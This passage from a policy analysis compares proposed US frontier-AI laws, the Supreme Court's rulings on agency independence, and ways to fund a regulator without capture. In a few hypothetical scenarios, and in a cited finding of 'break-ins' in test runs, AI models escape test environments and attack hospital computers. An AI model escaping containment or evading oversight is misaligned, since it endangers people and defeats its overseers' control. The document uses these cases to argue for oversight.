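King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because licensed auditors can change their methods as models change, while technical rules written into law would soon become outdated. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes that IVOs would compete and that the government could revoke their licenses. But competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient auditor, so the quality of the licensing would matter a great deal.

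Critics worry about who would do that licensing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary's job, with no Senate confirmation and no money authorized for the office. It also notes that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so as training gets more efficient, developers could build models as capable as those the bill would cover today without reaching the threshold.

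### Emergency orders

The strongest provision of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

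A provisional order could take effect as soon as the developer received it. The secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

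Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. This would let the government act quickly, but it would also let a hostile administration shut down a company's best model for 45 days with little evidence. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, but the secretary would also make the final decision.

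The bill would limit the government too. No federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a frontier model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, the government could no longer use export controls to suspend Anthropic's models for that reason. It could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, so the government and the developer would probably argue in court about the real reason.

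The power to stop "development" may also begin only partway through training. The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that a model halfway to that figure is not yet covered. A law meant to stop dangerous training runs should explicitly apply from the start of the run.

### Rival proposals

Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. According to AFP, the draft would let the government block the release or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, but only with a judge's approval. Developers would also have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and keep the models secure.

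Requiring a judge's approval need not cause much delay, since courts can issue emergency orders within hours. It would also protect companies from political retaliation, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its disputes with the administration. Evidence is a harder problem, because officials would have to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent, perhaps using tests that experts disagree about. AFP reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but wrote on X that he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

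Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes calls the agency a Department of Artificial Intelligence and reports that the pause would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. With the same chips and prices as before, a training run of that size would take about three days and cost $14 million. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, from 2023, took about twice as many operations.

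The agency would monitor models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which generally means losing the right to exist.

The summary defines superintelligence broadly, to include AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to what researchers usually call artificial general intelligence. Some people argue that existing models meet such a definition, so the ban could apply to products on sale today. A president or Congress could also prolong the pause by failing to set up the agency.

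Sanders mainly argues that it makes no sense to keep developing a technology that many experts say people cannot control. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable, a group campaigning for a halt to frontier development, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation. A pause would do more than the other proposals to prevent an accident during research, but it would delay useful work, and developers in other countries would not have to stop. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements and use export controls to deal with that problem.

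Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a Department of Energy testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, when the department asked, hand over information such as code, training data and model weights. They could not release a model without complying, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also propose a permanent oversight system to Congress. The bill would give the government much better information about unreleased models than it has now, but only limited power to act on it.

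The table compares the four proposals. The FRONTIER Act column describes the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who decides** | Commerce secretary and under secretary | Government officials and a judge | New federal department | Energy secretary |
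| **What triggers action** | 10²⁶ operations for most duties, imminent catastrophic risk for an order | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | 10²⁵ operations for the pause, superintelligence for the ban | 10²⁶ operations |
| **Covers research before release?** | Yes, including internal use | Unclear | Yes | Yes for testing, but not for stopping work |
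| **Who can stop a model** | Commerce secretary | Government, if a judge agrees | New department | Energy Department, but only its release and only if the developer does not cooperate |
| **Who pays** | Developers pay for audits and registration, taxpayers for the rest | Developers pay for tests, the rest is unclear | Probably taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| **State law** | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some laws, including California's | No override announced | No override |

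Two newer proposals had appeared by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast companies improve their models and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

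### A dangerous model that stays inside its developer

Suppose a very large developer has a new model that only its own staff use. An outside auditor concludes that the model could escape and attack hospital computers, with a serious chance of killing more than 50 people within weeks.

Under current law, nobody has to tell the government. If CAISI found out, it could advise the developer to stop but could not order it to. The FTC could ask a court for an injunction if it could show that an unfair injury to consumers was imminent. Export controls might stop foreign employees from using the model, but other employees could keep using it.

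Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that reached this conclusion would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could order the developer to stop the same day. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request, and the model could stay offline until the decision.

If the IVO thought the danger was serious but not imminent, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do. The bill would penalize a developer for failing to reply, but does not clearly penalize one that replies and rejects the recommendations. As written, the bill is therefore much weaker against dangers that are not imminent, though the under secretary might be able to close this gap through regulations.

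Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to ask a judge to block a model. AFP describes the power as covering a model's "release or use", which could include use by the developer's own staff. But Anthropic's spokesperson described a power over dangerous "deployments", a word that often means making a model available to others. Congress would need to settle whether the power covers internal use.

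The Sanders-Casar bill would probably have made it illegal to develop the model during the pause. After the pause, the new department could supervise the removal of the model's dangerous abilities. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department examine the model and warn Congress, but not stop the developer from using the model internally.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the staff began using it. That would be a better safeguard than waiting for an outside auditor to report the danger, as long as the evaluators were skilled enough to detect it.

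The secretary could issue emergency orders from the day the FRONTIER Act became law, but might have no licensed auditor reporting to the government for about 18 months. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing these auditors (IVOs), and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to hire one. Until an IVO began reporting, the secretary would depend heavily on developers' own reports and on whistleblowers.

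### Who would lose the power to regulate?

The binding rules for frontier developers now come mainly from states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. Much of the FRONTIER Act copies these duties, and it mainly adds the licensed IVOs and the emergency orders.

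In exchange, the bill would preempt, or displace, state rules for AI developers on third-party audits, incident reporting and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children and consumers and enforce laws that apply to everyone, so California's public nuisance case against OpenAI could probably continue.

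Supporters of preemption want one national standard. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that fifty sets of state rules would help China catch up, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Opponents fear that preemption would block action by the states, the only governments that have acted so far. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in a statement that state lawmakers had served as a backstop while Congress stalled.

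Both were talking about the June draft, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the labor federation AFL-CIO objected to the draft, while two technology trade groups supported it. In July Obernolte and Trahan limited preemption to catastrophic risk, and Rep. Trahan's office reports that Public Knowledge now backs the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) still calls for more. The narrower preemption also has no three-year limit, so states could not step in if Congress let the federal rules go out of date.

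Because the July bill does not set a later start date for preemption, state rules could lose their force as soon as it became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. Congress could easily close this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan has since published a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes other changes that Politico expected, including more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new models. The revision still has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. If states can always add stricter rules, companies and Republicans who want a single standard have much less reason to support the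 bill.

### Prospects after the election

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any not enacted before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. Sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

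Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if every member voted. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry.

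Public opinion could make a veto politically damaging. In a September poll by AP and the research group NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But that question combined AI with data centers, and Landes points out that local votes against data centers were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so some of the 56% may care little whether officials can halt an AI experiment.

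Democrats also disagree about how to proceed. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees, according to Lau and colleagues. AP reports that lawmakers have not settled the preemption question. But Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress, partly because state laws are putting pressure on the federal government to act.

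Disclosure and outside audit requirements seem most likely to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support them. A power to stop internal research would be harder to pass, and a pause on advanced development harder still. Sponsors could try to attach a modest bill to the annual defense act, as lawmakers are doing with limits on chip exports, because a president is less likely to veto a bill that funds the military. Sponsors would still have to decide how much state power to give up in exchange for Republican votes.

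## Can a regulator still be independent of the president?

The main AI bills of 2026 would give power over dangerous models to officials whom the president can dismiss. Until June 2026, Congress could instead have created an independent commission, an agency with several members and some legal protection from the president, as it did with the FTC in 1914. The Supreme Court then removed the most important part of that protection.

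### What independence used to mean

The law provides for five FTC commissioners. They serve staggered seven-year terms, so a new president cannot fill every seat at once. No more than three commissioners can belong to the same party. The third protection was for-cause removal, which meant the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

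The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, two years into his term. Humphrey died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The justices unanimously ruled for the executor. They reasoned that the FTC did not exercise the president's executive power because it mainly helped Congress, by investigating and filling in the details of laws, and the courts, by judging cases. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

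These commissions were never fully independent. Presidents chose their members and often their chairs, and could influence their budgets. Humphrey was hardly a neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch describes him as a party loyalist with close ties to lumber companies the FTC had investigated. Gorsuch was writing in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling that ended the FTC's protection. He also recalls that in 2025 the FCC's chair objected to a late-night host's remarks and hinted that the agency would act if broadcasters did not. The FCC had several members from both parties, but this did not prevent the threat.

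### How the FTC lost its protection

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Its chair, Lina Khan, soon resigned, as outgoing chairs usually do. In March Trump fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement because of the 1935 decision *Humphrey's Executor*. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled that decision.

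Chief Justice John Roberts argues that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president. The president needs officers to help him carry out the laws, but he cannot be responsible for officers he is unable to remove. The FTC carries out laws when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them, so in Roberts's view its commissioners are the president's subordinates. Roberts also relies on a 1789 debate in which, as he reads it, the First Congress recognized that the power to remove officers belonged to the president. He adds that protecting a commission from the president does not free it from politics, because it tends to depend more on Congress instead.

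Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replies that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. She reads the 1789 debate as settling whether the president could remove officers, but not whether Congress could limit that power. Congress had been setting such limits for commissions since 1887, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws. She also warns that the FTC's other two protections, party balance and seven-year terms, now mean little, because a president can fire everyone from the other party and end a term at any time.

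The decision formally covers only the FTC. But an agency that licensed AI models or ordered developers to stop tests would also be enforcing a law against private companies, which is what the majority means by executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect commissioners with such powers from being removed without cause. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy will change more sharply from one administration to the next.

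The court did not decide whether the president can personally fire the engineers and inspectors below the commissioners. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language on this was "extraordinarily broad". Gorsuch notes that the government had already weakened job protection for tens of thousands of federal posts in 2026 by classifying them as policy jobs. An AI inspector in such a post would have reason to hesitate before reporting findings unwelcome to the White House.

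### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the court protected one agency, the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. In August 2025 Trump had tried to remove Cook over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to let her stay while her case continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify removing her.

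The majority also upheld the for-cause rule, although the government had not challenged it. According to the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the court relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses insulated from politics. The First Bank's directors answered only to private stockholders. CRS infers that any other agency seeking an exception might need a similar precedent from the founding era. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the day's two decisions. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the exception as narrow.

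An AI agency would have a weak claim to independence from the president. Its supporters could argue that AI, like monetary policy, tempts presidents to seek quick gains and leave others to deal with the consequences. That is a good reason for independence, but the Supreme Court's test is based on history, and the founders had no independent body that licensed dangerous technology. Congress did not pass its first safety law for steamboats, whose boilers often exploded, until 1838.

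Putting the AI agency inside the Federal Reserve would probably not keep it independent of the president either. Congress put the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, inside the Federal Reserve, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could fire the bureau's director at will.

### Protections that remain

Congress can still set terms of office, but a term is now only a maximum, because the president can remove an official at any time. Senators have some influence over officials who want a second term, because the Senate must approve them again.

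Congress can also require an agency's leaders to have relevant expertise. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management. In 2025, however, the administration ran the agency through temporary heads whom the Senate had not confirmed, and one of them, David Richardson, had no background in the field. A law for an AI agency would need to apply its expertise requirement to temporary heads too.

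Published reasons and judicial review offer better protection. Congress could require the agency to publish its inspectors' findings, with dangerous details removed, and to explain any decision to reject them. These protections can work even when the president controls the agency. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the cancellation because the agency had not justified it properly. But in 1985 the court said that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to take no action against a particular company, and an agency would usually protect a president's friend by taking no action.

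The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission can act. The effect would depend on what developers may do while the commission can't act. Suppose an AI commission needs four of its five members to make a decision, and the president fires two. If developers need a license before they train a model, nobody can get a new license, including developers the president favors. If developers may train models until the commission tells them to stop, the commission can't stop anyone. The requirement therefore suits a licensing agency modeled on the FCC much better than an enforcement agency modeled on the FTC. But under licensing, it would also hold up careful developers until the Senate confirmed new members.

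Another option is an investigator that works for Congress. The majority in *Slaughter* says Congress may create independent bodies to assist it, as long as they do not exercise executive power. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress, and the president cannot fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar body for AI could question developers and publish what it learned, but could not order them to stop. It is less clear whether it could enter a private laboratory without the owner's consent. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies likely to lose their independence, so even a body that only investigates may not keep its independence unless it clearly belongs to Congress.

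Congress can also fund an agency outside the annual appropriations. The CFPB takes its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a law meets this requirement if it names the source of the money and its purpose.

That arrangement spares an agency from having to seek money from Congress each year but does little to protect it from the president. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who was both the CFPB's acting director and the president's budget director, declined to take the bureau's next payment. Later that year Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half. An AI law could at least require payments to arrive automatically, without a request from the agency's head.

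### What an AI law would have to spell out

Courts have also become stricter about how agencies use their powers. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began with a federal rule that made herring boat owners pay up to about $710 a day for government-approved observers on board. The fishing law was unclear about whether they had to pay. For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. An AI law that put inspectors in laboratories without specifying who pays for them would invite a similar lawsuit.

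Congress may still leave a decision to an agency if it says so. For example, it could tell the agency to define "adequate containment" by rule and list what the definition must cover. Judges would mainly check that the agency had stayed within its instructions and explained itself. Justice Gorsuch wants the Supreme Court to go further and limit how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. The court has not adopted his approach in full, but if it did, a narrow grant of power with clear criteria would be more likely to be upheld than a broad one.

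The other important decision of 2024 was *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, had found in its own proceedings that the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy had defrauded investors, and fined him $300,000. The Supreme Court ruled that he had a right to a jury because the fine was a punishment and the charge resembled traditional fraud. An AI developer accused of lying about safety would probably have the same right. A developer fined for breaking a new technical rule, such as a ban on connecting test computers to the internet, might not, because the court has let agencies judge violations of some duties that have no equivalent in older law.

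The safest way to fine companies is to copy the FCC's system, which the Supreme Court upheld by eight votes to one in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service says a law modeled on it should not impose interest or penalties on an unpaid fine, or let the agency use the fine against the company, until the government wins in court. But companies may now refuse to pay until the Justice Department sues, which it may never do. Congress could let the agency's own lawyers sue, but the president could also fire the official in charge of them.

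*Jarkesy* is less of an obstacle to ordering a developer to stop, the power that matters most for dangerous research. The right to a jury covers fines but generally not orders to stop an activity, so an agency could suspend a model without a jury trial. The table shows how a law could deal with all these rulings.

| Subject | Wording that invites trouble | Safer wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | "Advanced AI models" | A computing threshold that applies from the start of training and that the agency can raise or lower |
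| Stopping a model | "Take appropriate action" | Power to suspend training, internal use or release, with the evidence required and a time limit |
| Inspections | "Developers shall cooperate" | What inspectors may see, how often they may visit and who pays |
| Fines | "The agency may impose penalties" | The agency proposes a fine and collects it only after a jury trial or if the developer chooses to pay |
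| Inspectors' warnings | "The agency may consider" | The agency must decide by a deadline and publish its reasons |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, does not make clear whether it covers a half-trained model. The Commerce Department could no longer count on a court to accept its interpretation, and the training run might end before the court ruled.

### Halting a favored company's model

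On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) treats this as a warning. He argues that every regulator politicians have proposed would ultimately answer to a federal official whom the president can fire at will. He would rather have an independent board write safety standards and outside auditors check that developers meet them.

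His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a body run by the accounting profession. In 2001 its members became full-time and gave up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

Roberts argues for presidential control because voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which brings lawsuits against government regulation, gives an example of what can happen without that control in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. It says the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over a weak claim about a product hazard. An administrative judge sided with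 Leachco. Before dropping the case, the commission erased the judge's ruling so that other companies could not rely on it.

Suppose government inspectors find that an unreleased model has twice escaped from its test environment, and the developer's chief executive is a close ally of the president. The head of the AI agency decides to suspend the model for 45 days. The president tells her not to. If she refuses, he can fire her immediately, and her replacement can decide that the evidence is too weak to justify a suspension.

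Under the old rules, commissioners could have voted for the suspension without losing their jobs. They might not have, since the president's party would usually have had a majority. But at least two of the five would normally have come from outside that party. They could have read the inspectors' report and objected in public, and losing that ability may matter as much as losing their votes.

Voters might learn of the president's order only after a large accident. A second-term president will not face them again, though his party will. Accountability works better in a case like Leachco's, where the agency is too aggressive, because the company knows what is happening and can complain.

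Gadinis's auditors would do better at exposing the danger, because the president could not fire them. They could report that the developer had failed to meet the standard, which might alarm its insurers and customers, but they could not make the developer stop. Accounting standards are binding because governments require companies to follow them. In the United States the SEC enforces this requirement, and the president now controls the SEC. Gadinis is probably right that an agency under the White House would fail this test, but his board would also fail it without a government willing to enforce its standards.

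If the chief executive were instead a critic of the president, the agency might suspend the company's models without good evidence. Gorsuch worries that a company out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency but not pressure from several that all answer to the White House. The forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 makes that worry easy to understand. But the courts are more useful in this case than when the agency leaves a favored company alone. A suspended developer can sue and make the agency defend its evidence, but when the agency doesn't act, there may be nobody with a right to sue.

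Congress could reduce this imbalance by making the suspension automatic. The law could suspend a developer's license as soon as the developer reported that a model had escaped, and keep it suspended until the agency published its reasons for restoring it. The president could still get an ally's license restored, but an official would have to sign those reasons, and a company whose computers the model had attacked would have a better chance of challenging them in court.

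## How would a regulator be funded, staffed and protected from capture?

A law that suspends a license when a developer reports an escape depends on the developer noticing the escape and admitting it. To check for itself, a regulator needs engineers, computers and access to models. Whoever supplies them, whether Congress, the White House or the companies, gains some influence over what the regulator does.

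### What testing a model takes

By October 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the working budget nearer $15 million by counting part of a federal loan. That would pay for about 43 technical employees if the center spent nothing on computers, based on IFP's estimate that each costs about $350,000 a year with overheads.

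Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to receive £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2030, according to DSIT (2025), the British technology department. DSIT says the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Like CAISI, AISI cannot order a developer to stop anything.

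| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Money for about 30 to 40 people |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million, before the October increase | Over 100 technical staff |
| FTC (fiscal year 2025) | About $425 million | About 1,200 |
| FCC (fiscal year 2025) | About $390 million | About 1,400 |

The FTC and FCC have far more staff, but most are lawyers, economists, radio engineers and other specialists whose work has little to do with testing AI models.

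IFP thinks CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic tests and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and following developments in AI. Representative Obernolte has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a White House request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, while cutting the laboratory budget of its parent institute by 14%.

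Most of the cost is staff, because testing a frontier model is labor-intensive. Testers have to build the tests, sometimes with specialists in biology or computer security who hold clearances. They also have to find the software tools that bring out the model's full abilities, since a model that fails with one set of tools may succeed with another. Then they have to read the records. IFP describes testers going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed only because the question was flawed. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that an AI agent may book the right flight and still make a huge mistake on the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss.

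Computing costs less than staff, but IFP may have budgeted too little for it. The $84 million budget includes about $6 million for computing, or 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. Anthropic had to search 141,006 test runs to find six break-ins. If each run cost $50 (an invented price), repeating that many would cost about $7 million, so a regulator looking for rare failures would use up its computing budget on one developer.

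Funding alone doesn't guarantee access. The British institute has agreements with the major developers, but companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them.

### Who can cut the money?

Congress could fund a regulator through annual appropriations, fees for particular services, or a levy on developers, such as one based on computing use or revenue.

| Route | Who can cut the money | Whom the regulator has reason to please |
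| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual appropriations | Congress every year, and the White House by asking for less or delaying payment | Members of the spending committees and the president |
| User fees | Congress when it sets the budget or renews the fees, and companies if they can take their business elsewhere | Congress, and companies that want fast decisions |
| Levy on computing or revenue | Congress by changing the rate, and companies by spending or earning less | Congress, and possibly the industry's largest companies |

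CAISI depends mainly on appropriations, but politicians have weakened it without taking away its funding. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its test results, and Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House in June about reports that someone had ordered it to stop. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more money, but it could also make unwelcome findings easier to suppress.

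Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee's bill to put CAISI into law would also authorize funding for it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money before CAISI could spend it.

User fees make companies fund their regulator without necessarily giving them control of its budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the industry. It charges more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and in fiscal year 2025 it billed applicants about $318 an hour. The FCC collects its whole operating budget from the companies it regulates. In both cases Congress decides how much the agency may spend. Companies that dislike the fees have to lobby Congress, and sometimes they succeed. A 2024 law led the nuclear commission to cut its hourly rate for developers of advanced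 reactors to $148.

Fees are more dangerous when a company can choose its regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings banks and was funded by their fees, but a bank could switch to another regulator by changing its legal form. Washington Mutual, the largest bank it oversaw, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. For years, the office gave Washington Mutual passing grades while examiners found serious problems with the bank's mortgages. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. If five large AI developers funded an AI regulator, each could supply an even larger share of its income, so Congress should not let them choose between regulators.

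A levy avoids charging for each decision, but the regulator can lose revenue when it halts a developer's training. Suppose a charge on computing used for training raises $500 million a year, with a fifth from each of five developers. If the regulator halts one developer's training for six months, it loses $50 million, or 10% of its budget. The SEC avoids this problem because Congress sets its budget, and the SEC adjusts a tiny charge on share trades to raise about that amount. An AI regulator could do the same, and the other developers would then pay slightly more when one had to stop.

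### A $500 million regulator

A budget of $500 million a year for an AI regulator would exceed the FTC's. IFP says the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing AI as Britain does. On IFP's assumptions about overheads, contractors and computing, $500 million would pay for about 1,100 people.

The companies could easily afford the $500 million, which is about 0.07% of the $725 billion in capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. Split equally among five frontier developers, it would cost each $100 million, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. But an equal split would ruin a developer with $60 million in revenue, so charges would have to rise with size.

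Taxpayers could also afford to fund the regulator, at about $1.50 per person. The main argument for charging developers instead is that people who take no part in dangerous research should not have to pay to supervise it.

Who controls the budget also matters, because a developer can use its support for a fee to influence the regulator. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $2 billion. The developer would willingly pay $100 million a year for a regulator that promised quick answers, and a regulator that needed the developer's support to renew the fee would have a strong reason to make that promise. If Congress collected the same $100 million under a permanent law, the developer would pay just as much but have less to bargain with. The lower the fee relative to the cost of delay, the more useful it is to the developer as a way to influence the regulator.

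### What happened when drug companies paid the FDA

The best evidence on this bargain comes from the FDA. In the 1980s the agency often took more than two years to decide on a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. In fiscal year 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.7 million. Fees now supply nearly half of the FDA's total budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs.

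The act expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry. Congress has to approve the fees, but it has little time to rewrite the deal, because many reviewers could lose their jobs if the fees lapse. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a minimum, so lawmakers can't simply replace taxpayers' money with the companies'.

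Decisions became much faster, but in 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the deadlines also did harm. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline, then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
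| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If companies withdrew 2 of every 100 drugs approved at other times (an invented rate), an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10 of every 100 approved just before the deadline. The interval would run from fewer than 3 to about 36. The estimates are imprecise because drug withdrawals are rare.

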